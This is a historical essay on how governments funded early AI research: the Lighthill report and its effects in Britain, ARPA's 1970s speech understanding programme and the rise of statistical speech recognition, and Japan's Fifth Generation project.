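In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London titled *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), define AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how humans or animals embody them. He complained that Lighthill did not recognise this "even as a proposition to be refuted".

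Agar's research helps to explain why they talked past each other. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he was likely to judge category B inadequate whatever stage it had reached.

### What the council wanted to hear

Agar also found that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" while presenting his report as independent. Later writers put this more strongly. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" about the expected findings. In his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

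The report's effect on Michie is easier to document than the SRC's intention. Lighthill's survey of the whole field helped to settle a dispute about Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, where other departments resented a group that had so much talent and publicity and did so little teaching. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill recalled with satisfaction that the atmosphere created by his report had let the university reorganise its AI work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Michie accepted early retirement that year.

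### Did British AI collapse?

The usual account is that the Lighthill report set back AI research in Britain. An introduction to the archived report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Some histories add that the report discouraged funding in America, although ARPA had already begun tightening its conditions in 1969.

Haigh disputes that there was an "AI winter" (a period of reduced funding and interest) in the 1970s. Membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. He thinks that a few elite laboratories suffered and that their members later wrote the histories. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, he dates the real winter to the bursting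 of a government-funded bubble in the 1980s.

But memberships measure interest rather than grants or jobs, and Haigh has no figures for Britain. The surviving British evidence is patchy, but it suggests that the field grew slowly rather than collapsed. In *AI and the study of mind* (2002), Aaron Sloman describes returning to Sussex in October 1973, after a year at Edinburgh, and founding an undergraduate programme in cognitive studies with three colleagues. The programme later grew into a school of the university. Sussex researchers at first worked by modem on a PDP-10 in Edinburgh, so Edinburgh did get its American computer. But the council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, made no major new push in AI until 1982. In October of that year, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer were still recommending a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff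 and facilities.

In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), the former civil servant Martin Lam plausibly explains how a report without spending recommendations could have this effect. He had served on a jury and on a government research board at about the same time, and in both, well-meaning people who did not know what to decide seized on any firm opinion offered. Lam thought that most of those Lighthill influenced had never read him but knew he was against AI, and that this tipped decisions that might otherwise have gone either way.

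### Alvey

Funding returned because the Japanese government had announced an ambitious plan for a new generation of computers. British ministers responded by setting up a committee under John Alvey, and in April 1983 they accepted most of its advice. According to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, the programme would cost £350 million over five years, with £300 million of research in industry and £50 million in universities and similar institutions. The government would pay for all the academic work and half the industrial work, about £200 million in total. AI, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems", was one of four areas, alongside software engineering, microchips and interfaces between people and machines.

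Companies had to collaborate, share results with their partners and license them to others on reasonable terms. The committee had wanted the government to pay 90% of the cost of some industrial projects. Ministers refused. Lord Trefgarne, whose view of what research was for was close to Lighthill's, told the House of Lords that companies with so little at stake might do research "just for the sake of research".

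The requirement to work with industry had a drawback. In his doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), Leo Keliher found that the programme committed £150 million to 115 firms for 198 projects. He argued that large defence and telecommunications companies steered the programme towards their short-term interests, because industry had the technical expertise and a dominant role in the directorate. The Alvey committee had stated few objectives, which made it easier for the biggest companies to do this, whereas vague objectives at IPTO had left researchers free to explore.

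Brian Oakley, who directed the programme, conceded in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact had been less than optimal and that support for research could not create high-technology industries on its own. He credited it with improving collaboration between companies and universities and producing a pool of highly skilled people. Lam, after reading the official review of the AI part, concluded more harshly that the large sum spent had mostly produced means of doing research rather than products.

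Some of Alvey's products appeared after 1988. The programme helped to pay for Poplog, a set of AI programming tools from Sloman's group at Sussex. Poplog's most successful offshoot, a data-mining program called Clementine, came from a company founded in 1989. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) assessed value for money in March 1988, a few months before the programme was due to end. The government's full evaluation, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991), allowed only three more years for results to appear.

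### Was Lighthill right?

Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". Lam checked his judgements one by one and found that more were right than wrong. Useful programs did come from narrow, specialised work, and dictation and general-purpose robots were still out of reach in 1990. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected.

Lighthill reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a broad system that learned and handled a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. Fifty years after his report, such systems exist, and a single one can translate, write programs and describe pictures. He expected the field to split, but it has largely come together. He refused to speculate beyond 2000 because he thought anything later was too uncertain to guide decisions. That is a reasonable rule for a funder setting a budget,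 but it cannot support a conclusion about whether a field has a future.

Lighthill also judged the field by its old promises, which was a poor test. Missed predictions could show that Herbert Simon and other enthusiasts were bad forecasters, which McCarthy more or less admitted, but not whether the research was stuck, because the standard depended on how much people had boasted. The same researchers would have passed with the same programs if they had promised less. And because the field advances irregularly, even an honest measurement in 1972 would have been little help in predicting its state in 1982.

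Nobody can measure how much the lost decade reduced Britain's supply of trained people. Part of the shortage predated the report. Sutherland, who was defending the field, wrote in 1972 that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had one postgraduate course in AI, which he thought poor. He advised against spending £1 million at once because there were so few first-class researchers. Lack of money was also not the only reason people left. Max Clowes, a vision researcher who had drawn Sloman into AI, left Sussex around 1980 because he found progress too slow, likening it to inching up a vertical ice-face.

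Still, Britain was short of trained people when funding returned. The Alvey committee wanted 780 more graduates in information technology. When Lord Avebury asked whether the government would provide them, Trefgarne promised to write to him. The official reviewer later listed an estimated 150 to 200 additional academic staff in AI among the programme's gains. In the mid-1980s, Britain was funding a research community it could have started building in 1972.

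To do that, Sutherland had wanted the SRC to send good students to the American laboratories, give them a compatible computer to come home to, and support anyone capable of a real contribution for five to seven years, with plenty of studentships. Funding people on this small scale would have given Alvey more people to hire, but it would probably not have brought general-purpose AI much closer, since Edinburgh's robot needed at least ten minutes to find the edges of a cup and saucer in a picture.

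## Speech recognition in the United States, 1966–1990s: a target met and a programme ended

In 1966, seven years before the SRC published Lighthill's report, the US Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reached a similar verdict on machine translation. Its chairman was John Pierce, an engineer and executive at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory. The committee advised the US government to spend its translation money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". Government support for machine translation shrank sharply afterwards.

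Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969 in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America, "Whither Speech Recognition?". He argued that people hear part of what someone says and guess the rest from what they know about the language and the subject, rather than recognising one sound after another. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine that typed whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English, and he saw little use for a less capable machine.

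He was ruder about the researchers, comparing most of them to mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers. He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", saying that they built elaborate systems at great expense and learned nothing clear from them.

John McCarthy, who later defended AI against Lighthill, conceded that the results of speech experiments were often obscure and that speakers leave out sounds that listeners have to supply. But he argued that when someone gives a computer commands for a limited task, the program can know as much as a person about which sentences make sense. The best program he knew of in 1969 recognised 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy, which he thought was not yet good enough to be useful.

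Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, which borrows the title of Pierce's letter, recounts that the letter led Pierce's own laboratory, Bell Labs, to stop its speech recognition research. A visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it some years later. McCarthy believed instead that Pierce had already ended the work at Bell and was addressing the people who funded everyone else.

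If so, ARPA, the largest funder, ignored him. It began its biggest speech programme two years after the letter and kept it going until 1976. The linguist Mark Liberman blames Pierce's two attacks for a "funding winter" from 1975 to 1986, but the dates of ARPA's programme fit that explanation badly.

### A target with numbers

Lawrence Roberts, the director of ARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971. According to the National Research Council, he did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce chaired. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow the programme with another five-year project.

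Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) record how the researchers negotiated the target. Bill Woods, who worked on the programme at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), recalled that ARPA had first asked a group of experts for a system that could, within three years, understand a 10,000-word vocabulary from any number of speakers, in real time and despite noise. After a couple of days, the experts replied that they could not do that but had a good chance of meeting reduced objectives in five years. The group, led by Allen Newell, cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words and allowed an artificial grammar and a narrow subject.

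Most of the programme's researchers agreed with Pierce that listeners depend on knowledge, and they had some evidence. In an early experiment, people tried to identify sounds from spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in speech change over time. They got about 25% wrong, even though they could list several possibilities for each sound. In a second experiment, a computer searched the vocabulary for words that fitted these partial readings, and people used their sense of grammar and meaning to choose among them. They identified 96% of the words, and nearly all the errors were confusions between "a" and "the".

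Pierce had concluded that the task was hopeless, but the researchers thought they should give computers the same kinds of knowledge. Hearsay-II, one of Carnegie Mellon's systems, had separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could build on them or add alternatives. BBN built a system called HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean". SRI and the System Development Corporation (SDC) worked together on another.

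Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, attributed the slow pace of speech research to the difficulty of choosing a design. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, he wrote that the designer of a speech system faced ten to fifteen major decisions, each with three to ten workable options. He put the number of possible designs at between one million and a hundred million. The decisions affected one another, so nobody could test them one at a time without building a whole system. His group therefore built several "throw-away" systems, each deliberately ignoring some parts of the problem to learn about others.

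### How Harpy worked

Harpy, the most successful system, grew out of a comparison of two of these earlier attempts. Hearsay-I, which the group demonstrated in June 1972, got 69% of sentences wrong across a wide range of tasks. Dragon, from April 1974, got 51% wrong but was five to ten times slower. In his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Bruce Lowerre analysed which design choices accounted for the differences and combined the best of them in Harpy.

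Harpy's designers built a network in advance that contained every sentence a user was allowed to say. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a toy grammar in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Every sentence begins with "please", followed by "help" or "show". "Help" is followed by "me" or "us". "Show" is followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". The grammar permits six sentences, and each is a path through the network from start to finish.

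A program then replaced every word with its possible pronunciations and adjusted the places where words meet, because people run words together. The network for the full 1,011-word vocabulary had 15,000 nodes, and a PDP-10 computer took 13 hours to build it.

Harpy cut speech into short segments and worked through them in order. At each segment it extended every surviving path by one step, added up how well each path had matched so far, and dropped those that scored much worse than the best, a method called beam search. The right sentence could therefore survive a few badly matched sounds. Harpy kept more paths and ran more slowly when many had similar scores than when one was clearly ahead, but it usually had to examine only about 3% of the nodes.

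Harpy could not recognise a sentence outside its network. With the toy grammar, it would have matched "please show everything to us" to whichever of the six permitted sentences sounded most similar.

Reddy and Erman and colleagues give enough detail to compare the system with each part of the target:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, without pauses between words | Connected |
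| Speakers | Many, and cooperative | Three men and two women |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Language | Artificial grammar, narrow task | Requests for documents, with an average of 33 possible next words |
| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
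| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |
| Date | Within five years | First demonstrated in September 1976 |

A sentence counted as understood if Harpy produced the right request, even if it got a word wrong. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reports 91% accuracy for whole sentences.

The other systems did worse. Hearsay-II misunderstood 9% of sentences with a simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. HWIM misunderstood 56%, and SDC's system 76%. The National Research Council says that nobody tested the system that SRI and SDC built together, but Erman and colleagues report that SDC's system was tested on 54 sentences and that SRI's part ran only with a simulated word recogniser. SDC most likely tested its own version.

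These figures overstate Harpy's lead, because the teams had chosen languages of very different difficulty. At an average point in a sentence, Harpy had 33 possible next words, SDC's system 105 and HWIM 196. If every word in a seven-word sentence had the average number of options, HWIM would face about 260,000 times as many possible sentences as Harpy. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, and the 1971 target let each team decide how large it would be by choosing its own language.

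### Why ARPA stopped

ARPA ended the programme in 1976 and did not fund the second five years. People close to it disagreed about whether it had succeeded. Reddy called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI that researchers had fulfilled "on time and within budget". J. C. R. Licklider, who had served on Newell's study group, also thought it had met its main objectives. But according to the National Research Council, some researchers and some ARPA managers believed it had failed.

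They could disagree about this because ARPA had not settled the details of the tests at the start. For example, Erman and colleagues give the goal as "many cooperative speakers", while the National Research Council describes it as a limited number of people. Harpy's five speakers easily satisfy the second version, but anyone who wanted to call the programme a failure could point to the first.

The narrow grammar was probably a bigger handicap than the wording. A general watching a demonstration would want to try a sentence of his own, which Harpy would interpret as a request for a document. Licklider said the programme had not come up with "a conspicuously good demonstrable device", and that many people felt speech understanding was ahead of its time. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, though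 he did not think this was insurmountable.

George Heilmeier, the director who wanted proof of AI's military worth, was also sceptical. In the *Allen Newell Interview* (1991), Newell discusses Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI research, especially speech recognition.

The workshop minutes suggest that funding was in doubt before anyone knew the result, so a better score might not have saved the programme. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's first demonstration, ARPA's Major Carlstrom told researchers and officials from other agencies that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He said ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level, and he wanted to know what the other agencies planned to spend.

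The programme's goals did harm mainly by keeping the teams on a narrow problem after it had stopped being informative. As early as November 1973, Arthur Samuel, an AI pioneer at Stanford, argued that the groups had effectively shown the limited task to be achievable. He wanted ARPA to drop it and work on general English, rich enough for people to address a computer as they would a thirteen-year-old. Had ARPA taken his advice, it would have had much less to demonstrate in 1976 but would have spent three more years on this more important problem. Some observers, cited by the National Research Council, saw the episode as a warning against imposing short-term goals and milestones on an immature field. This is only partly convincing, since the researchers had negotiated the goals themselves and one team met them on time.

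### Probabilities instead of rules

Dragon, the slow system from 1974, proved more important than Harpy. James Baker and his wife Janet became interested in speech in 1970 as graduate students at Rockefeller University, after seeing its waveforms on an oscilloscope. Rockefeller had neither speech experts nor enough computing power, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon. James Baker treated speech recognition as a statistical problem, using a technique called a hidden Markov model.

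The model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the sounds a speaker means to produce. Each state has a certain probability of leading to each possible next state, and a certain probability of producing each kind of noise that a microphone might pick up. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from recordings instead of writing rules by hand. The program then looks for the sequence of words that best explains the recording:

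P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first term on the right measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely people are to say them. To take invented figures, suppose a recording scores 0.6 for "till Bob" and 0.4 for "tell Bob", but people say "tell Bob" twenty times as often. Multiplying the two terms makes "tell Bob" about thirteen times as probable. The program has used something like the knowledge of Pierce's listener, which it acquired by counting.

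According to Reddy, Dragon's network contained only grammatically acceptable sentences. A later account quoted by the National Research Council therefore exaggerates when it says Dragon had no knowledge of English grammar and "nothing but numbers". The same account calls Dragon "way out of step with the mainstream" at Carnegie Mellon, and Dragon's mathematics did come from outside AI, from work on hidden Markov models at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Lowerre left the transition probabilities out of Harpy, the system that met ARPA's target, although they were part of the method that would later dominate the field.

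ARPA still paid for Dragon. The Computer History Museum attributes the variety of Carnegie Mellon's systems to Reddy's willingness to let his students pursue different ideas. ARPA's contract set a fixed target and date, but within it Reddy, as head of the laboratory, was funding people rather than specific projects. The programme therefore does not clearly support either side of the argument about milestones, because its most valuable result came from work that the contract paid for but had not specified.

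The Bakers earned their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, one of the few places still working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Frederick Jelinek's group there was developing statistical models of which words tend to follow which. The Bakers' program could handle 1,000 words, but it took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979, frustrated that IBM seemed reluctant to sell something simpler, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982.

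Their company released a continuous dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997, more than twenty years after James Baker's first system. Much of the delay was due to a lack of computing power. The Bakers began building the product only after they realised in late 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough for it. If ARPA had funded the second five years, researchers could have collected more recordings and refined their models sooner, but they would still have had to wait for faster machines.

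### The same test for everyone

DARPA, as ARPA was now called, resumed large-scale speech research in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing programme. By February 1986 it had enough projects to hold a workshop (Baumann, ed., *Speech Recognition*, 1986). Liberman credits the revival to Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager who found a way to answer Pierce's complaint that speech researchers attracted money through glamour and deceit.

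Wayne's answer was common task evaluation, in which competing systems are given the same test at set times and scored the same way. DARPA and the researchers agreed on the rules beforehand, having learned from the quarrel over Harpy. The National Bureau of Standards (later the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which had no system of its own to promote, helped run the tests on shared recordings. In a 1991 note on DARPA's speech and language programmes, Wayne wrote that they "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

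The idea was unpopular at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought the project was hopeless and that measuring it would not change that. Speech researchers felt as if the repeated tests had put them back in first grade. Yet people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, because they could see immediately from a shared score whether a change had helped. Wayne could also show his superiors a falling error rate. Groups without DARPA funding, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, asked to take part too.

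In the late 1980s Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, used DARPA money to develop Sphinx, which the Computer History Museum calls the first speaker-independent system. Harpy had needed 20 training sentences from each speaker. When Reddy's group tried a much easier task, recognising strings of digits, without training on each speaker, the error rate rose from 2% to 7%, and to 11% over the telephone.

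By the mid-1990s, research prototypes had vocabularies of 1,000 to 2,000 words and understood almost 90% of what people said to them. Harpy had reached 95% in 1976, but the newer systems had a harder task because their users were strangers who spoke spontaneously, choosing their own words to ask about travel or find their way around a city. Error rates from different tests are a poor measure of progress unless someone also accounts for the difficulty of the task, which is why Wayne's shared recordings were so useful.

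Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, described remarkable progress over the previous ten years but judged speech recognition still significantly worse than human listeners. It worked reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet places, but even a little noise could degrade it severely. As of 2026, neural networks have largely replaced hidden Markov models, and ordinary phones transcribe everyday conversation in many languages, though noise and overlapping voices still cause mistakes.

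### What the tests rewarded

The National Research Council found that regular evaluations led every participant to adopt the most successful techniques quickly, but may also have narrowed the range of approaches. Critics saw the evaluations as a sign that DARPA had become less interested in basic research. Nobody seems to have counted the abandoned approaches, so the extent of any narrowing is unknown.

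The mechanism is plausible, though, because a team with a new method usually starts behind teams that have spent years refining an old one, and an annual ranking gives it a strong reason to switch to the old one. Once everyone has switched, a funder with twenty groups no longer has twenty independent chances of a breakthrough. This probably made sense for speech in the late 1980s, when hidden Markov models already worked and mostly needed improvement. It would have made much less sense in 1971, when nobody knew which approach would work. If ARPA had ranked the teams every year and moved its money to the leader, the Bakers might never have had time to finish Dragon.

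The 1971 target had a different fault. It set a single pass mark, five years away, without fixing the difficulty of the language or the rules of the final test. A team could pass by choosing an easier grammar, and afterwards nobody could agree on what the pass meant. Reddy's comparisons within his own laboratory were more informative, because he ran different systems on similar tasks to find out why one did better. In 1974 they showed that Dragon made fewer mistakes than Hearsay-I but was much slower. A funder choosing between them then might well have picked Hearsay-I, but faster computers soon made up for Dragon's slowness.

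## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1993: a ten-year plan tied to one approach

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) chose both the target and the design for its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, whereas ARPA had set its speech teams a target but let them choose their own designs. MITI settled on one style of programming and special machines to run it, then funded eleven years of research on them. The announcement alarmed Western governments, which responded with programmes such as Alvey in Britain and Strategic Computing in the United States. The project met its main technical target, but almost nobody outside it adopted the machines.

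### Three years of planning

*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) collects the organisers' accounts of how the project began. From 1979 to 1981, about a hundred specialists from universities, government and industry held well over a hundred meetings. Japanese computers had caught up with the best foreign ones, and MITI wanted its next national project to contribute original science, with the risks that involved. The committee discussed supercomputers, workstations and large databases, but built its plan around machines that reason with stored knowledge. The first four generations of computers had differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips, while the fifth would differ in how it worked.

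In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the research. The plan gave it three years for basic technology, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype. The prototype was to have about a thousand processors and perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS), where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. MITI later added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. It spent about ¥8 billion on the first stage, ¥22 billion on the second and nearly ¥25 billion on the last. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

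Most of ICOT's researchers were engineers on loan. According to Creative Computing (1984), a computer magazine, ICOT had 42 researchers in April 1984: 35 from eight companies, four from the national telephone company and three from MITI. The companies also provided about a hundred people part-time but had not yet contributed any money. Michard (1992) reports that ICOT had about 200 people by 1992, including some foreign visitors.

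### A program made of facts and rules

In most programming languages, a programmer tells the computer what to do step by step. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the machine draws conclusions from them. The best-known language of this kind is Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972. A Prolog program can be three lines long:

```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cleo).
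grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines give the facts that Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cleo. The third is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. In it, `:-` means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and".

To find Ann's grandchildren, a user types `grandparent(ann, Who)`. The machine matches this to the rule, so X is Ann. It looks for a child of Ann and finds Ben, then looks for a child of Ben and finds the answer, Cleo. If Ben had no children, the machine would go back and try Ann's next child. The same program also answers the opposite question, `grandparent(Who, cleo)`. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022) makes this flexibility part of its test for whether a language counts as Prolog. One short program must be able to both join two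 lists and take a list apart.

Logic programming also looked well suited to machines with many processors. If Ann had ten children, ten processors could each check one child, and in principle the programmer would not have to specify how to divide the work.

The planners expected this approach to produce machine intelligence because they thought of intelligence largely as knowledge plus inference. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* calls "logical inference using knowledgebases" the central function of future information processing. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, expected inference machines to replace general-purpose computers. His *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) describes a translation program as a store of dictionaries, grammar and common-sense rules, with an inference engine that uses them to analyse one language and produce another. A program that answered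 questions could have the same structure. DENDRAL had already done well in a narrow field by drawing on expert knowledge, so it was reasonable to hope that much more knowledge and much faster inference would extend this success.

The speed was less helpful than it sounds. According to Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Prolog systems managed at most 40,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS) when MITI announced the project. Reaching 100 million LIPS meant a 2,500-fold improvement, but the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described could cancel out that gain within a few extra steps of search.

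### What ICOT built

ICOT began with Prolog and built its own workstations to run it. But Prolog had no built-in way for several processes to run at once and exchange information, which a parallel machine needs. Kazunori Ueda, an ICOT researcher, designed a simpler language that had this ability, and ICOT built a new language, KL1, around it.

In KL1, each rule starts with a test. The machine commits to a rule whose test succeeds and never goes back to try another. In the family example, a machine that picked the wrong child of Ann would be stuck unless the programmer had written the search by hand. ICOT had therefore given up much of what made logic programming attractive for reasoning. Körner and colleagues think this may have reduced the project's impact. Warren, whose work underlies most Prolog compilers, considered KL1 too low-level for most users, who now had to plan the parallel work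 themselves. His objection was serious, though he had a stake in it because he was developing a rival language that kept Prolog's search.

On speed, a later evaluation led by Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, reports 150 million LIPS. The other results are also easiest to see next to the aims:

| Aim | Result by 1992 |
|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 150 million, near the bottom of the range |
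| A complete system based on logic | Parallel inference machines in five versions, and an operating system, PIMOS, with about 133,000 lines of KL1 |
| Knowledge-processing applications | Demonstrations in chip design, molecular biology, theorem proving, language and legal reasoning, none in regular use by customers |
| Inference machines in place of general-purpose computers | No adoption by manufacturers |
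| Original research for other countries to use | Hundreds of papers, and free software that mostly needed ICOT's own machines |

The speed figure slightly overstates ICOT's achievement, because a KL1 inference does somewhat less than a Prolog inference. Even so, Warren compared building a whole computer system on these principles to climbing Everest or putting a man on the Moon.

ICOT also trained people. Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, wrote that hundreds of young researchers from companies and universities had learned the state of the art there and taken it home. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, also counted the training of a generation of computer scientists among its effects. Borrowing staff spread this expertise but made the research harder. Warren complained that most staff came for only three years and that, as far as he knew, ICOT could not choose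 them. By 1984, however, more than half of the first group planned to stay longer.

The project changed how governments abroad paid for research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that European companies and universities had very little contact before it, even within one country. The European Commission responded to the project with ESPRIT, a joint research programme that has continued as the EU's framework programmes. The latest of these is Horizon Europe, with its consortia and work packages.

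### The evaluators of 1992

On 3 June 1992, during its final conference, ICOT held a closed workshop to assess the project. The *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (ICOT, 1992) lists ten foreign speakers with ten minutes each. One of them, Ehud Shapiro, who had designed a language that influenced KL1, describes the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" in which a "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged two MITI officials to extend ICOT's life (Shapiro, 1992). He adds that, as far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated their talks, so perhaps their opinions were sensible. Most of the speakers, however, had spent a decade working on the same ideas.

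Bibel was open about this. He had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and accepted that readers might consider him biased. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, sets out four ways to judge the project:

- An accountant would check the original targets. Bibel's feeling was that ICOT had met all the core ones.
- A journalist would compare the results with public expectations, which were exaggerated.
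- An economist would call the project a total failure, since its economic impact was "probably close to zero".
- A scientist would compare the world with the project to the world without it.

Bibel chose the last and called the project an "outstanding success". He cited the use of one language for both hardware and software, the speed gained from parallel processors and Japan's new standing in computer science. He also thought ICOT had proved that logic made software production orders of magnitude faster, because its staff had written so much parallel software in about two and a half years. This was his impression, as nobody had measured the difference by writing the same programs in a conventional language. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) also believed ICOT's claims but warned that the outside world considered them unproven.

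Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had worked with ICOT and liked its people, was more critical. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens (1992) said that a whole useful computing system could be built on logic programming, but that it was not so much easier to use that people would switch immediately. He also said that knowledge-based programs ran no faster on special hardware than on general-purpose hardware, and that the world would probably not adopt such systems as a major alternative to existing methods. He was completely confident only that Japan had become more visible in computer science.

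Stevens thought outsiders struggled to reach a verdict on the project because they did not know whether it was basic research or advanced development. A negative result in basic research is useful knowledge, whereas people call a development project a failure if no product follows. He wanted research funders to be able to "distinguish between negative results and incompetence". The silent group raised the same problem, but ICOT produced machines, software and papers throughout, and the evaluators still could not agree on what they were worth.

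Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project achieved its goal of publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community, and that industrial competitiveness was never its goal. The early record partly supports them. Shapiro wrote in a 1982 report that the project was meant to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' knowledge. But the same report gave the ultimate goal as integrated systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade. Hervé Gallaire, who had directed a similar laboratory in Europe, never believed in the grandest parts of the plan, but he says in *Report on FGCS Project* that he had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology by the end. It is also unclear why MITI needed so much hardware if it wanted only basic research.

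### Cheap processors, scarce knowledge and neural networks

The hardware aged quickly. By 1992 advanced commercial processors ran logic programs as well as ICOT's workstations, and perhaps better. Warren thought that commercial machines with several processors might come close to ICOT's parallel machines if they ran ICOT's software.

Figures from Koichi Furukawa, ICOT's deputy research director, help to explain this. The number of circuits on a chip was quadrupling roughly every three years. If a special design ran logic programs ten times faster than an ordinary processor (an invented figure), and ordinary processors also became four times faster every three years, the advantage would disappear in five years. Designing and building the special machine would take up several of those years. Computer companies could spread the cost of each new processor over many customers, while ICOT had to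 redesign its machines for very few. Bibel conceded that general-purpose machines might be winning for now, but was convinced that special hardware would eventually become crucial for logic. Special chips did later become crucial to AI, but for the arithmetic of neural networks rather than for logic.

ICOT's own researchers had seen how much a better method could achieve on a commercial computer. In tests that Fuchi reported in 1987, one program took 112.5 seconds to analyse the grammar of an English sentence on a single-processor VAX. A newer program, which the researchers had designed with parallel machines in mind, took 1.75 seconds on the same computer, although it also used a different compiler.

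Expert systems, the most obvious use for inference machines, disappointed for a different reason. Many Japanese companies tried them, but an official summary of the project notes concerns that AI would not spread further because nobody had established reliable techniques for developing it. People had to collect the knowledge, write it down as rules and keep it up to date. Fuchi listed acquiring, representing and processing large amounts of knowledge among the basic problems. Yet ICOT's headline target measured only how fast a machine could process rules, and even at 150 million LIPS a machine can infer little from too few rules. A separate national project took over the work on large electronic dictionaries.

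Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write, returned to prominence in the second half of the project. Treleaven argued that MITI had no alternative when it chose logic, because neural networks were then "a good seven years away". He overlooked statistical methods, which IBM was already using for speech. He also said that the plan for MITI's next programme, Real-World Computing, was almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan with "logic" replaced by "neural networks", which would mean that MITI had changed its approach but not the way it planned.

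### Choosing an approach and fixing the choice

MITI could have chosen one approach without fixing the choice for ten years. Gallaire made a good case for choosing one. He recommended that any new centre "stick to one type of technology", especially when little is known about it, because researchers then see a problem from several related angles and progress on one part helps with the others. For example, KL1's parallel software gave ICOT ideas for managing stores of knowledge. Stevens pointed out that only Japan was willing to pay to find out whether a whole computing system could run on logic.

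One country's bet on a single approach does little harm if other countries try different ones, but some copied Japan's. Warren notes that new institutes in Sweden and elsewhere in Europe had "very similar research directions" to ICOT's, so they shared its risk.

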